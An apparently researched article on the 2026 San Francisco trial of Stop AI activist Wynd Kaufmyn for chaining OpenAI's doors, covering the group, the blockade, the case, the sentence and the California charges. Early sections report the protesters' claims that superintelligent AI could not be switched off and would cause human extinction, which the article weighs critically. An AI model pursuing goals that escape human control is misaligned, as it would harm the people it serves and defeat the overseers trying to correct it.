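# The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn for blockading OpenAI's headquarters

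## Stop AI and the blockade of February 22, 2025

In June 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher, of four misdemeanors, which carry at most a year in county jail. The charges arose from a blockade of the headquarters of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on February 22, 2025. Members of Stop AI, a Bay Area protest group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on the most advanced artificial intelligence, chained the front doors shut and sat in front of them until police removed some of the group. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She and her co-defendants did not deny the blockade but argued that they were trying to prevent human extinction.

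Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. People draw the line between them in different places. In a profile of Stop AI for the magazine UnHerd, Morgan (2026) counts a system as AGI once it is as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI has used a stricter definition, “AI systems that are generally smarter than humans”, according to KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster. The company's stated purpose is to build AGI, and it says it is doing so in a way that “benefits all of humanity”.

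Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI kills all human beings. This could happen if an AI has badly specified goals. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a powerful machine is told to make as many paperclips as possible and eliminates humanity in the process. Other people worry more about human beings misusing AI to wage war or spread disease. Some industry leaders share the protesters' fears. In 2023, as Morgan recounts, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind publicly ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Experts disagree sharply about how likely extinction is.

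### The group and its demand

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both came from Pause AI, a movement that began in Utrecht in 2023 and uses only lawful means to campaign for a halt to frontier AI development. Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to break the law. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organization Pause AI US, told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) that she “kicked them out” after disagreements over lawbreaking.

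The new group stayed small. The Register counted four full-time members in Oakland and about 15 part-time volunteers, figures repeated in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a persistent critic of the movement. Most of the core members once shared a house in West Oakland. When Kaufmyn's trial was about to begin in June 2026, about 20 members stood with her on the steps of City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to send anyone, according to its article *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

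Stop AI's description of what it wants to ban has varied with the speaker and the date. In its notice for the February 2025 protest, the group called on the US government to shut down OpenAI, close any other company building AGI, and ban AGI permanently. Three months later, Kirchner told Campbell (2025), in *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence*, that the group wanted to ban both AGI and ASI. In November 2025, Matthew Hall, the interim leader, mentioned only superintelligence to Levy (2025) in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*.

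An undated proposal by Stop AI goes much further, asking governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video entirely, and to track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons. The group also wanted to cap the computation used to train a neural network, initially at 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly what GPT-4 took, and eventually at 10^12. The lower figure looks like a mistake. The group justified it by comparison with IBM's Watson computer, which ran at 80 teraflops, but teraflops measure operations per second, while the cap applies to total operations. An ordinary laptop can perform 10^12 operations in seconds. Taken literally, the lower cap would outlaw nearly every neural network in commercial use, including the single-purpose tools that the group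 said it wanted to spare.

Stop AI has consistently called for a permanent ban. In October 2025 a long list of public figures, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry, also called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but theirs would end once there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Stop AI does not include such a condition because the group believes nobody could ever meet it.

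### The argument from missing proof

Stop AI argues that companies are trying to build a system smarter than any person, and that nobody can show by experiment, before it exists, that it will stay safe forever and never come to want something that leads to human extinction. The group notes that humans have caused the extinction of many less intelligent species. It also argues that nobody could turn the system off once it existed, so a mistake could not be corrected. It concludes that nobody should build the system, even if it might help with cancer or the climate. In a Stop AI press notice before a court date in November 2025, Kaufmyn said, “As a scientist I know that we can never have experimental evidence” of such a system's lasting safety before somebody builds one.

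The premise about experiments is hard to dispute, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. No experiment can prove that a new technology will stay safe forever, and people keep inventing things anyway. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether failure in this case would be total and irreversible, and whether it is likely enough to matter.

A Stop AI press release from October 2024 put the probability of extinction from AGI above 99 percent, on the ground that nobody can prove otherwise. Remmelt Ellen, one of the organizers, admitted in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that this was “a reasoning leap” and tried to supply the missing steps. Ellen argued that complex machinery that interacts with the world eventually fails in ways its engineers did not foresee, and that any control system can catch only some of these failures. Machine parts also work well in conditions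 that kill people, such as extreme temperatures. Over time, Ellen argued, the variants of hardware and code that create the conditions they need will outlast the rest, and the environment will become lethal to humans whatever the AGI as a whole “wants”.

Even people who take AI risk seriously objected to this. One commenter replied that only a fringe minority of those concerned about the risk believe the 99 percent figure, and that putting it in bold made the group easy to dismiss. Another, commenting on the copy of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong, warned that Stop AI's natural allies in Pause AI would have to disown the claim. The commenters were right about the number. If nobody can prove that AGI is safe, the danger is uncertain, and it takes much more argument to show that death is nearly certain. Ellen also made a more modest, precautionary argument that developers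 should not build AGI unless they have a sound model that keeps the long-term risk below some tiny threshold. That argument does not depend on the 99 percent figure, and it is closer to what Kaufmyn says.

The organizers also disagreed about timing. Ellen thought “AGI in a year” made no sense. Kaufmyn told reporters in November 2025 that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years.

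Stop AI planned to win its ban through mass recruitment. Its proposal cited research, which it credited to Erica Chenoweth, on the success of peaceful protest against tyrannical governments once 3.5 percent of the population takes part, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. The group planned to attract them through blockades, following the model of the British climate group Just Stop Oil, and promised that it would “never turn violent”. Weiss-Blatt points to harsher language from its founders. According to Techdirt, Reichstadter wrote in September 2024 that if people treated AGI developers in proportion to the danger they pose, many of the developers would have a bullet through the head.

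### Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner

Kaufmyn was 68 when the jury convicted her. She came to the Bay Area as a graduate student at Berkeley, drawn by its radical politics, and stayed. She taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years and was a labor organizer there. She met Kirchner and Reichstadter at a demonstration in support of Palestine outside an air force base, where they told her about Stop AI, and she began going to the group's meetings. By early 2026 she was on its leadership council.

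Talks on AI persuaded Kaufmyn that the danger was of a different order from her other causes. She told reporters in November 2025 that there were many reasons to worry about the technology, but that she had learned at these talks that every human life was at stake, and much sooner than most people would think. She still held her older political views. She blamed the trouble with AI on “corporations running the world” when she spoke to Morgan, and she described her work with Stop AI as anti-establishment and anti-fascist. A person could share those views without believing that AI threatens human extinction, but she and her co-defendants put extinction at the center of their defense.

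Reichstadter, in his mid-forties, has a degree in physics and mathematics and worked as a jeweler for 20 years. He left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign in California. He had far more protest experience than the other two. In 2022 he held a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, and then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. In 2025 he held a hunger strike outside the AI company Anthropic. His standing in Stop AI is unclear. According to Morgan, he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, and the group said publicly in April 2026 that it had removed both founders the year before. Yet he stood beside Kaufmyn at City Hall in June 2026, and Gazetteer SF described him as a current affiliate.

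Kirchner, the youngest at 27, moved from Seattle to start the group. He had been an electrical technician, a neuroscience student and a delivery driver. Techdirt reported that he lived in a homeless shelter for four months after the move. Friends told reporters that the thought of AI harming his sister consumed him. Stop AI expelled him in November 2025 after he assaulted Hall, and he then disappeared.

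### The blockades of 2024

Stop AI's campaign began in September 2024, though Reichstadter later spoke of blocking OpenAI's doors “from October to February”. According to the group, its members blocked the road in front of OpenAI at 1515 Third Street on September 12 and the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street, on September 24 and October 21. The group named only Kirchner and Reichstadter, not Kaufmyn, as facing trial for these three actions.

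The protesters planned for a trial from the start. Before the October action, Ellen explained in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that they would sit down at the Florida Street gate at noon, accept arrest, return to the gate on their release, and repeat this until a court held them in custody. They would then plead necessity, the defense that breaking the law was excusable because it prevented a greater harm. Ellen hoped that winning might leave them free to keep blocking the entrances of AI companies. Their announced aims were to be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and to get the public's attention, and a trial offered more public attention than the blockade.

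### February 22, 2025

Stop AI advertised the February event as a “legal protest” at 1455 Third Street, from 2 to 4 p.m. on a Saturday. Its two themes were the closure of OpenAI and the death of Suchir Balaji, a former employee who had accused the company in *The New York Times* of breaking copyright law. Balaji was found dead in his apartment in November 2024. Stop AI asserted in the notice that somebody had killed him. That claim is unproven, and the county medical examiner ruled the death a suicide.

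According to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, the group also announced beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors. The word "legal" can therefore have applied to only part of the afternoon.

The fullest eyewitness account is by Brian Krans, who photographed the protest and wrote about it for KQED that December. Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn that the group was about to lock the doors, that a company trying to build something it admitted could kill everyone should not exist, and that anyone who agreed was welcome to join “this act of civil disobedience”. Reichstadter then said that OpenAI was not a legitimate business and that people had a “right of necessity” to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to their lives. He put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked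 it. Soon he and others were sitting in front of the door.

The account of what happened next comes mainly from *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), a press release in which the prosecutor, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins, summarized the trial evidence. OpenAI called 911 and asked police to remove the protesters. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters, including Kaufmyn, refused. Police cited them and cut the chain from the door, using bolt cutters according to Techdirt.

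Sources differ on whom the police took away. Fox LA, citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reported three arrests for trespassing. Golden Gate Xpress, a student newspaper, identified the people in the police van as Jacob Freeman, Derek Allen and Reichstadter. KQED reported that officers detained several people, including Kaufmyn, and Gazetteer SF reported that she was arrested, while the District Attorney mentions only citations. These accounts may be compatible, because police in California can arrest a person for a misdemeanor and then release them with a citation, a written notice to appear in court. Kaufmyn may have been released this way while others were taken away in the van. None of the accounts lists Kirchner among the people detained.

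The District Attorney and KQED both describe a chain on the doors, a lock, people sitting in front, and police. KQED's article omits the offer of the sidewalk, where the protesters could have kept their audience and their message without obstructing the entrance. The District Attorney's release doesn't mention that February 22 was a Saturday. According to KQED, OpenAI's offices were closed.

No published account of the blockade describes an employee trying and failing to get in or out. Even if the offices were closed, people may have been inside, and somebody at OpenAI knew enough about what was going on to call 911. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) speaks of blocked access, but while the doors were blocked, it is unproven that anyone was kept in or out. KQED adds that all three defendants “readily admit they prevented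 business operations at OpenAI as charged”. If the offices were closed, it is not obvious which operations those were. The admission fits the three 2024 blockades better, since they fell on weekdays, but Stop AI did not name Kaufmyn as a defendant in those.

Some reports describe the scene incorrectly. Levy wrote in November 2025 that three members had “chained themselves to the doors” the year before to try to stop employees from going to work. The blockade was in February 2025, and the chain went through the door handles. KQED and the District Attorney both describe the protesters as sitting in front of the chain, unattached. (Reichstadter did chain himself to a security fence in Washington in 2022.) Levy has a basis for the motive, because Kirchner announced that the group would “try to prevent them from building that AGI system”, but the blockade was on a Saturday, when the offices were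 closed and there was little chance of keeping employees from work.

In the headline and opening sentence of the press release, the San Francisco District Attorney says Kaufmyn chained the doors. The more careful summary of the evidence further down attributes the chain to “the protesters” and names Kaufmyn only among those who sat in front of it and refused to move. KQED reported that Reichstadter placed the chain.

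## The case from charge to jail sentence

Wynd Kaufmyn's trial began more than 15 months after the blockade. The court first planned to try her with Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, the founders of Stop AI, but repeatedly postponed the joint trial. When a jury heard the case in June 2026, Kaufmyn was the only defendant. Prosecutors appear to have filed the charges in 2025, judging by the court number, 25404422, but neither the District Attorney nor the local press gave the date.

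| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 22, 2025 | Stop AI blockades OpenAI's headquarters |
| November 21, 2025 | The joint trial is due to start, but the court postpones it to December 5. Kirchner fails to appear, and OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices |
| December 4, 2025 | Police arrest Reichstadter outside OpenAI |
| December 5, 2025 | The second trial date; the trial moves to January 29 |
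| January 29, 2026 | The third trial date passes without a trial |
| May 28, 2026 | The court orders Kaufmyn to appear |
| June 1, 2026 | The court calls her case for trial |
| June 9, 2026 | The District Attorney announces the guilty verdict |
| June 22, 2026 | Sentencing |
| August 14, 2026 | Kaufmyn surrenders to serve her jail term |

### The joint trial

On November 21, 2025, activists and reporters gathered on the steps of the courthouse on Bryant Street. Reichstadter told them he would do “whatever it nonviolently takes” because his children's future was at stake. Levy reported from the steps under a headline announcing the start of the trial, but the hearing ended in a continuance, or postponement.

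According to KQED, Judge Maria Evangelista left it to the future trial judge that day to decide whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had to obey a subpoena to testify. She also issued a bench warrant for Kirchner, an order to arrest someone who has failed to come to court.

It is unclear which protests the joint trial would have covered. Levy connected it with the arrests at the chained doors, while KQED described charges from continued protests that began in 2024. If the trial included the 2024 blockades, the two men probably faced more charges than Kaufmyn did. The trial evidence that the San Francisco District Attorney later summarized concerned only February 22.

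### Kirchner's disappearance

Kirchner missed the hearing during a crisis inside Stop AI. Earlier that month he had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, in what Goldman calls an internal dispute. In a statement reproduced by Techdirt, Stop AI said that it had kept Kirchner from accessing its funds, expelled him, and warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. The group explained on social media that the attack and Kirchner's statements had made its members fear he would get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies.

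By the group's account, Kirchner seemed to calm down after the assault. When members met him later that day, he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. They were still in touch with him on the evening of Thursday, November 20. Just before 4 a.m. the next day, he posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI, according to an article in The Atlantic excerpted in *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*. Later that morning, members went to his West Oakland home and found it unlocked and empty.

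OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the same day. Wired broke the story, which Techdirt summarized. OpenAI told employees in an internal alert that a Stop AI activist had expressed interest in “causing physical harm to OpenAI employees” and might have tried to acquire weapons. Its communications team shared three pictures of the man on Slack. According to the copy of Wired's report in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, someone in a police scanner recording named him and alleged that he might have bought weapons to attack more OpenAI sites.

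The public evidence for the most serious allegations against Kirchner is thin. Futurism, drawing on The Atlantic, reported that he had allegedly threatened to shoot and kill OpenAI workers. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed that he owned a weapon or could get one. During the lockdown, a member of OpenAI's global security team told staff that there was “no indication of active threat activity”. Police often relay information over the radio before anyone has checked it, so a scanner recording cannot establish that Kirchner had bought a gun. But Stop AI had strong reasons to play down the danger, since it had promised never to turn violent and Kirchner was its co-founder. Even so, it was worried enough to report him to the police and start notifying the security staff of AI companies.

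Two weeks later Kirchner was still missing. Futurism reported that his friends feared for his safety and that the police feared he might attack OpenAI employees. Kaufmyn, who was due to stand trial beside him, told The Atlantic that Kirchner had “the weight of the world on his shoulders”. When a reporter from Gazetteer SF asked about him at a press conference on the day her trial was called, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and pleaded with him to get in touch, saying that the group was worried about him and could learn from its mistakes. Nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he disappeared.

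The bench warrant concerned only Kirchner's missed hearing, not the alleged threats. California courts try people who are charged together in a single trial unless a judge orders separate ones. Because Kirchner, one of the three defendants, could not be found, Kaufmyn's joint trial could not go ahead as planned.

### Reichstadter's arrest

A judge had barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises after an earlier arrest with members of Stop AI. On Wednesday, December 3, he announced on X that he would keep protesting there, writing that the days left to end “the race to superintelligence” were “dwindling rapidly”. Police arrested him outside the headquarters the next day. On Friday, December 5, the second date set for his trial, he was in San Francisco County Jail without bond, according to KQED.

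Reichstadter was arrested 13 days after the lockdown, and OpenAI had reason at the time to be nervous about anyone connected with Stop AI. Nothing in KQED's report suggests that he threatened anybody. He allegedly broke the order by protesting in a place the judge had told him to avoid, after saying publicly that he would. Willfully disobeying a court order is a misdemeanor in California, so the arrest could have led to another charge.

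He had left jail by June 1, when he spoke at City Hall, at times close to tears, about the need to ban AI development. He may have been free by February, when UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) described a conversation with him on a walking trail, but that conversation may have taken place before his arrest.

What happened to Reichstadter's charges is not publicly reported. Gazetteer SF described Kaufmyn in June as the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco, so a jury there had not already tried him. Prosecutors may have dropped his case, he may have pleaded guilty or reached some other settlement, or a judge may have separated his trial from Kaufmyn's and left it for later. The outcome of the alleged violation in December is also unreported. Public reports therefore only partly explain why Kaufmyn stood trial alone. Kirchner had vanished, but Reichstadter was standing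 a few feet from Kaufmyn an hour before she was due in court.

### The trial in June 2026

The trial did not start on January 29 either, and no public explanation has emerged for the four-month delay that followed. A judge had quashed the subpoena to Altman in December. On Thursday, May 28, the court told Kaufmyn to appear the following Monday. She complained that this left Stop AI, which had wanted a trial largely for the publicity, little time to drum up attention.

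Stop AI held a press conference at City Hall an hour before the hearing on June 1. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the safety nonprofit Evitable, urged people to take direct, nonviolent action immediately. He compared the AI companies to someone putting "a gun to all of our heads". Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail but guessed she would get closer to 30 days, and said she was "willing to accept the consequences".

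Judge Michael Begert presided. Rose Mishaan defended Kaufmyn, and Assistant District Attorney Michael Foley prosecuted, with help from an investigator and two paralegals. Mishaan planned to use a necessity defense. Kaufmyn expected the trial to take about ten days if the judge allowed that defense and less time if he did not.

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the conviction on Tuesday, June 9, and Local News Matters reported it the next day. June 9 is the firmest available date for the end of the trial, though the jury may have reached its verdict slightly earlier.

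Much less is known about what happened in the courtroom. Gazetteer SF, which followed the case more closely than most, built both of its articles around press conferences outside City Hall, and the District Attorney's account is a victory announcement. Neither describes how the lawyers chose the jury, who sat on it or how long it deliberated. The jurors cannot have deliberated for very long, though, because the court had to fit jury selection, testimony, closing arguments and deliberation into the seven weekdays from June 1 to June 9.

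The only witness named in either account is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who testified as an expert for the defense. The prosecution's evidence covered the 911 call from OpenAI and the officers' offer to let the protest continue on the sidewalk. The District Attorney named none of the prosecution's witnesses, though police officers and someone from OpenAI would have been the obvious people to testify about the call and the offer.

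Kaufmyn said afterwards that the verdict had surprised her, given Russell's testimony, and that it “really made me disappointed in humans”. The verdict seems somewhat less surprising given that she and her co-defendants had openly admitted the conduct at issue, so her hopes depended on the jury accepting an excuse for it. According to ynet's Israeli report *הראשונה בעולם* (“the first in the world”, 2026), the jurors were not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. That wording presupposes that they were free to consider the question.

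District Attorney Jenkins said the verdict sent "a resounding message" against the idea that protesters may endanger public safety to get what they want. She mentioned no injury or emergency in her summary of the evidence, though chaining a door shut can be dangerous because people inside may need to escape a fire. Foley, whose comment was narrower and easier to defend, thanked the jurors for staying focused on the facts and the law.

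### The sentence

Kaufmyn remained free between the verdict and the sentencing on June 22. According to Mishaan, Begert dismissed one of the four counts, interference with a business, on First Amendment grounds, leaving three convictions.

Kaufmyn and Mishaan described the sentence at another press conference outside City Hall. Kaufmyn was to spend 14 days in jail, pay fines and fees, and stay at least 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters. She could settle the fines, whose amount Gazetteer SF did not report, with 128 hours of community service.

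Mishaan explained that each day Kaufmyn spent in jail would count as two, so she would serve seven days of her two-week sentence. California ordinarily credits county jail prisoners who behave and cooperate with four days for every two in custody. The press accounts are therefore consistent, although IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) described a seven-day term and Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* a two-week sentence.

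In *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, a statement for the Human Rights Research Center, Khan (2026) condemned Kaufmyn's imprisonment and asked the authorities not to punish activists disproportionately for peaceful protest and free expression. Kaufmyn's protest was peaceful, but the police had offered to let her keep protesting a few feet away, and she was convicted over the blockade and her refusal to leave it. Her jail term was half what she had predicted and a small fraction of the year she could have received.

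In another San Francisco case that August, pro-Palestinian protesters who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge received 30 days in jail, according to *Golden Gate Bridge Palestine protesters were looking at over 5 years* (David, 2026). They had faced more than five years, and the local news site Mission Local called the outcome a win for them. Their longer term makes sense because blocking a major bridge disrupts far more people than blocking the front door of a closed office. One pair of cases cannot establish the usual sentence for a blockade, but Kaufmyn's 14 days seem consistent with the bridge sentence.

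The stay-away order gives critics of the sentence a better argument. The required distance of twenty yards (60 feet) appears to put the public sidewalk off limits, so Kaufmyn could no longer protest even where the police had suggested. She had refused to leave when the police asked, she showed no sign of regret, and Reichstadter had allegedly returned to the building in defiance of a judge. A court could reasonably want to keep her some distance from the doors for those reasons, but it is less clear why that distance had to include the sidewalk.

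Mishaan said the defense would challenge the order at the next court date. Gazetteer SF did not report her grounds or how long the order would last. The order may have had little practical effect on Kaufmyn, who said the group had already begun to shift its attention from AI executives to the legislators in City Hall.

### Jail and afterwards

Kaufmyn had almost eight weeks to prepare. Shugerman (2026) profiled her for the San Francisco Standard in *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI*, which describes her on August 13, her 69th birthday and the day before she was due to surrender. She altered an old pair of jeans while she talked to reporters about going to jail. She planned to have dinner with friends at a favorite restaurant in Oakland, and she was also picking up coffee and doughnuts for a send-off outside the Hall of Justice at 850 Bryant Street the next morning.

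Kaufmyn began her jail term on Friday, August 14. The press covered her jailing far more than the trial, and within days of her surrender, outlets in the United States, Britain and Israel had run her story. She told reporters that she was ready to go to jail to “sound the alarm”, and ynet quoted her as saying that she was not the one who should be in prison.

On Wednesday, August 19, she spoke to Democracy Now! by telephone from San Francisco County Jail. She began with the argument she had hoped to put to the jury, that companies were racing to build systems that would take control and might kill everyone. She then spoke of harms she believed AI was already causing: Israel's use of it to find targets in Gaza, surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. She accused the heads of technology companies of knowing the risks and not caring. The program's written introduction quoted her on surveillance,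 jobs and deaths but left out her remarks about extinction.

Kaufmyn had seven days to serve, so she was due for release around August 20 or 21. The reports from her time in jail were published around then or earlier, and none describes her release.

By early December 2026, no report had appeared of an appeal or of a ruling on the stay-away order. A person convicted of a misdemeanor in California has 30 days from the judgment to file a notice of appeal, so Kaufmyn's deadline would have been about July 22. Someone who appeals a misdemeanor jail sentence is entitled to bail during the appeal, but Kaufmyn went to jail in August. She may not have appealed, or she may have appealed and decided to serve the week anyway, which would fit her statements since 2025 that she was willing to go to jail. Misdemeanor appeals go to a division of the same superior court and seldom attract reporters, so one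 could have gone ahead without coverage.

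## The four charges and the First Amendment

Prosecutors charged Wynd Kaufmyn under four sections of the California Penal Code. Two cover interference with a business, and the other two cover unlawful gatherings.

| Section | What the prosecution had to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 602.1(a), interfering with a business | She intentionally interfered with a lawful business open to the public by obstructing or intimidating people who were trying to do business there, and she refused to leave when the owner, or an officer acting for the owner, asked her to | Guilty; the judge later dismissed the count |
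| 602(k), trespass with intent to interfere with a business | She willfully entered someone else's land or building, intended as she entered to interfere with the business there, and did interfere with it | Guilty |
| 407, unlawful assembly | She willfully joined a gathering of two or more people who met to commit a crime, or to do something lawful in a violent way, and she knew the assembly was unlawful | Guilty |
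| 409, refusal to disperse | She was present at a riot, rout or unlawful assembly, an officer lawfully ordered her to disperse, and she willfully stayed | Guilty |

### Interfering with a business

Section 602.1(a) carries the lightest penalty of the four charges, at most 90 days in jail and a $400 fine (FindLaw, 2025). The others each carry up to six months in jail, California's default maximum for a misdemeanor.

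The prosecution had its strongest evidence on Kaufmyn's refusal to leave when the police, at OpenAI's request, asked the group to move. Two other parts of the offense were harder to prove.

One requirement is that the business be "open to the public". Shops and restaurants plainly meet it, but OpenAI's headquarters is an office building, and most of the company's customers reach it over the internet. February 22, 2025 was also a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Prosecutors could answer that the phrase describes a kind of business, not its opening hours, so the law still protects a shop after it closes for the night. That reading is sensible, but it helps them only if OpenAI's headquarters admits the public on other days, and no published account of the trial mentions evidence that it does.

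The prosecution also had to show that Kaufmyn obstructed or intimidated “those attempting to carry on business, or their customers”. A security guard or an engineer working on a weekend might have counted as someone trying to do business. Somebody at OpenAI did call 911, but a person can call the police about a chained door without having tried to use it. Kaufmyn and her co-defendants made the prosecution's task easier by telling reporters that they had prevented business operations, though this admission doesn't show whether the building was open to the public.

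A neighboring provision, section 602(o), would have avoided both difficulties. It covers people who refuse to leave private property that is *not* open to the public after an officer asks them to go at the owner's request. This fits the events of February 22 quite well. Kaufmyn was not convicted under it, and prosecutors have not publicly explained their choice of charges.

Reichstadter told the crowd that OpenAI was “not a legitimate business”, which suggested another objection, since section 602.1(a) protects only lawful businesses. The objection is weak because no government had outlawed AGI development, and a business does not become unlawful just because its critics have good reasons to want it banned.

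Section 602.1 also exempts anyone on the premises who is engaging in activities that the California or United States Constitution protects. No statute can make constitutionally protected conduct a crime, but the exemption lets a defendant argue that the law didn't apply to her, which is simpler than asking a judge to strike it down. She still has to show that the Constitution protected what she was doing.

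### Trespass with intent to interfere

Section 602(k) applies to both open and closed premises, and it does not require anyone to ask the trespasser to leave. It has no written exemption for protected activity. But *CALCRIM No. 2930. Trespass* (2025), the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction on this offense, requires the prosecution to prove that the defendant already intended to interfere with the business when she entered. Someone who walked up to OpenAI's doors to hear the speeches, and only then decided to sit down, would not be guilty.

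The evidence of a plan was good. Stop AI had announced the sit-down in advance, and Kirchner told the crowd before anyone attached the chain that the group would "put our bodies on the line", as KQED reported. The prosecution had to connect these statements to Kaufmyn because other people had made them.

California courts allow jurors to infer a trespasser's intent from what she did. *In re Ball*, a 1972 appeal court decision, upheld the conviction of a man who had set up a table in the Disneyland parking lot to collect signatures for an antipollution measure. He had asked for permission five days earlier, and Disneyland had refused. He came anyway and would not leave until a police officer cited him. The court held that these facts were enough to show he knew he would interfere with the park's business. Kaufmyn also refused to leave, and she sat in front of a locked door, which is a much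 plainer obstruction than setting up a table in a parking lot.

Kaufmyn's reason for blocking the door matters to the necessity defense, but it does not defeat the intent element. After a San Francisco jury returned a mixed verdict on protesters who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge, defense attorney Shaffy Moeel said that "moral conviction is not criminal intent", according to American Community Media's *'Moral Conviction is Not Criminal Intent'* (2026). The two are different, but a person can have both. Kaufmyn could have intended to obstruct OpenAI as a way to save humanity.

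The best objection is that nobody can interfere with a business while its offices are closed. Prosecutors must prove actual interference, and the California Supreme Court has enforced that requirement. In *In re Wallace* (1970), Justice Mosk cleared three people who had handed out leaflets protesting the effects of automation on farm workers, beside a mechanical tomato harvester on display at a county fair. The main prosecution witness, a deputy sheriff, conceded that visitors could walk around the protesters and inspect the harvester freely. Mosk concluded that there was no evidence of obstruction.

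In Kaufmyn's case there was a barrier but perhaps nobody who wanted to get past it, whereas the fair had plenty of visitors and no barrier. If *Wallace* means that the prosecution must produce someone the protest delayed, the published evidence is not enough.

*Ball* suggests that the prosecution needs to prove less. The table stood where a tram carrying up to 150 people let off its passengers, and Disneyland's head of security had to have the tram unload elsewhere. Kaufman counted this as interference, although nothing in the opinion suggests that any visitor missed a day at the park. OpenAI similarly had to call the police, and its front entrance was unusable until they cut the chain. A technology company also carries on business when its offices are closed, since its products keep running and somebody has to guard the building. Section 602(k) covers interference with the business itself,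 whereas section 602.1(a) covers only interference by obstructing or intimidating people. The Saturday objection is therefore weaker under section 602(k), and the jury could reasonably reject it, though the prosecution would have a much stronger case if the blockade had been on a Monday.

Another jury might have disagreed. On July 2, 2026, less than a month after Kaufmyn's conviction, the jury in the bridge protest trial split 11 to 1 in favor of acquittal on a charge of trespassing to interfere with a business, and the judge declared a mistrial on that charge. Those protesters had stopped traffic for about four hours. The same jury convicted all seven defendants of unlawful assembly and one of them of refusing to disperse.

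### Whether a peaceful sit-in can be an unlawful assembly

The District Attorney listed the unlawful assembly charge under section 407, which only defines an unlawful assembly. Section 408 makes it a crime to take part in one, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2685. Participating in an Unlawful Assembly* (2024).

Nobody has accused Kaufmyn of violence on February 22, and the leading case on unlawful assembly seems at first to help her. *In re Brown*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1973, arose from a student strike at San Francisco State College. On January 23, 1969, about 1,000 people defied an administrative ban by holding a noon rally on campus. The college and then the police declared the assembly unlawful, and within minutes officers encircled those who remained and arrested more than 400. Twelve people convicted of unlawful assembly and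 disturbing the peace challenged their convictions, and the court freed them all.

Under section 407, an assembly is unlawful if people gather to do “a lawful act in a violent, boisterous, or tumultuous manner”. The court held in *Brown* that this part of the definition applies only to assemblies that are violent or that pose a clear and present danger of imminent violence. It reasoned that public fear of a large, noisy crowd with unpopular ideas cannot by itself justify breaking up the crowd. The official jury instruction now leaves out “boisterous” and “tumultuous”.

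But people can also form an unlawful assembly by gathering "to do an unlawful act", and the court did not require violence for this kind of assembly. It defined an unlawful act as conduct that state law makes criminal, so breaking a college's own ban on rallies would not be enough. The twelve escaped conviction on this ground because, when they held their rally, the law covered people who gathered to commit a crime only if they then separated without committing it or advancing toward it. The legislature deleted that condition later in 1969. A group that meets to commit a crime and then commits it now fits the definition, even if its members behave calmly.

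In December 1964, students at Berkeley occupied Sproul Hall, the university's administration building, to protest its rules on political speech. Some stayed after the building closed at 7 p.m. In *Buckley v. Bacon* (1966), Justice Molinari found no violent or tumultuous conduct, but he held that the sit-in was an unlawful assembly because the students had gathered to commit a crime, refusing to leave a closed public building. The state supreme court later criticized him for disregarding the condition about separating, which was still in force in 1964. That condition has since been removed, so his result now fits the text of the law.

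A peaceful sit-in can be an unlawful assembly if the sit-in is itself a crime. If Kaufmyn and the others gathered to trespass at OpenAI, the prosecution didn't need to prove any danger of violence.

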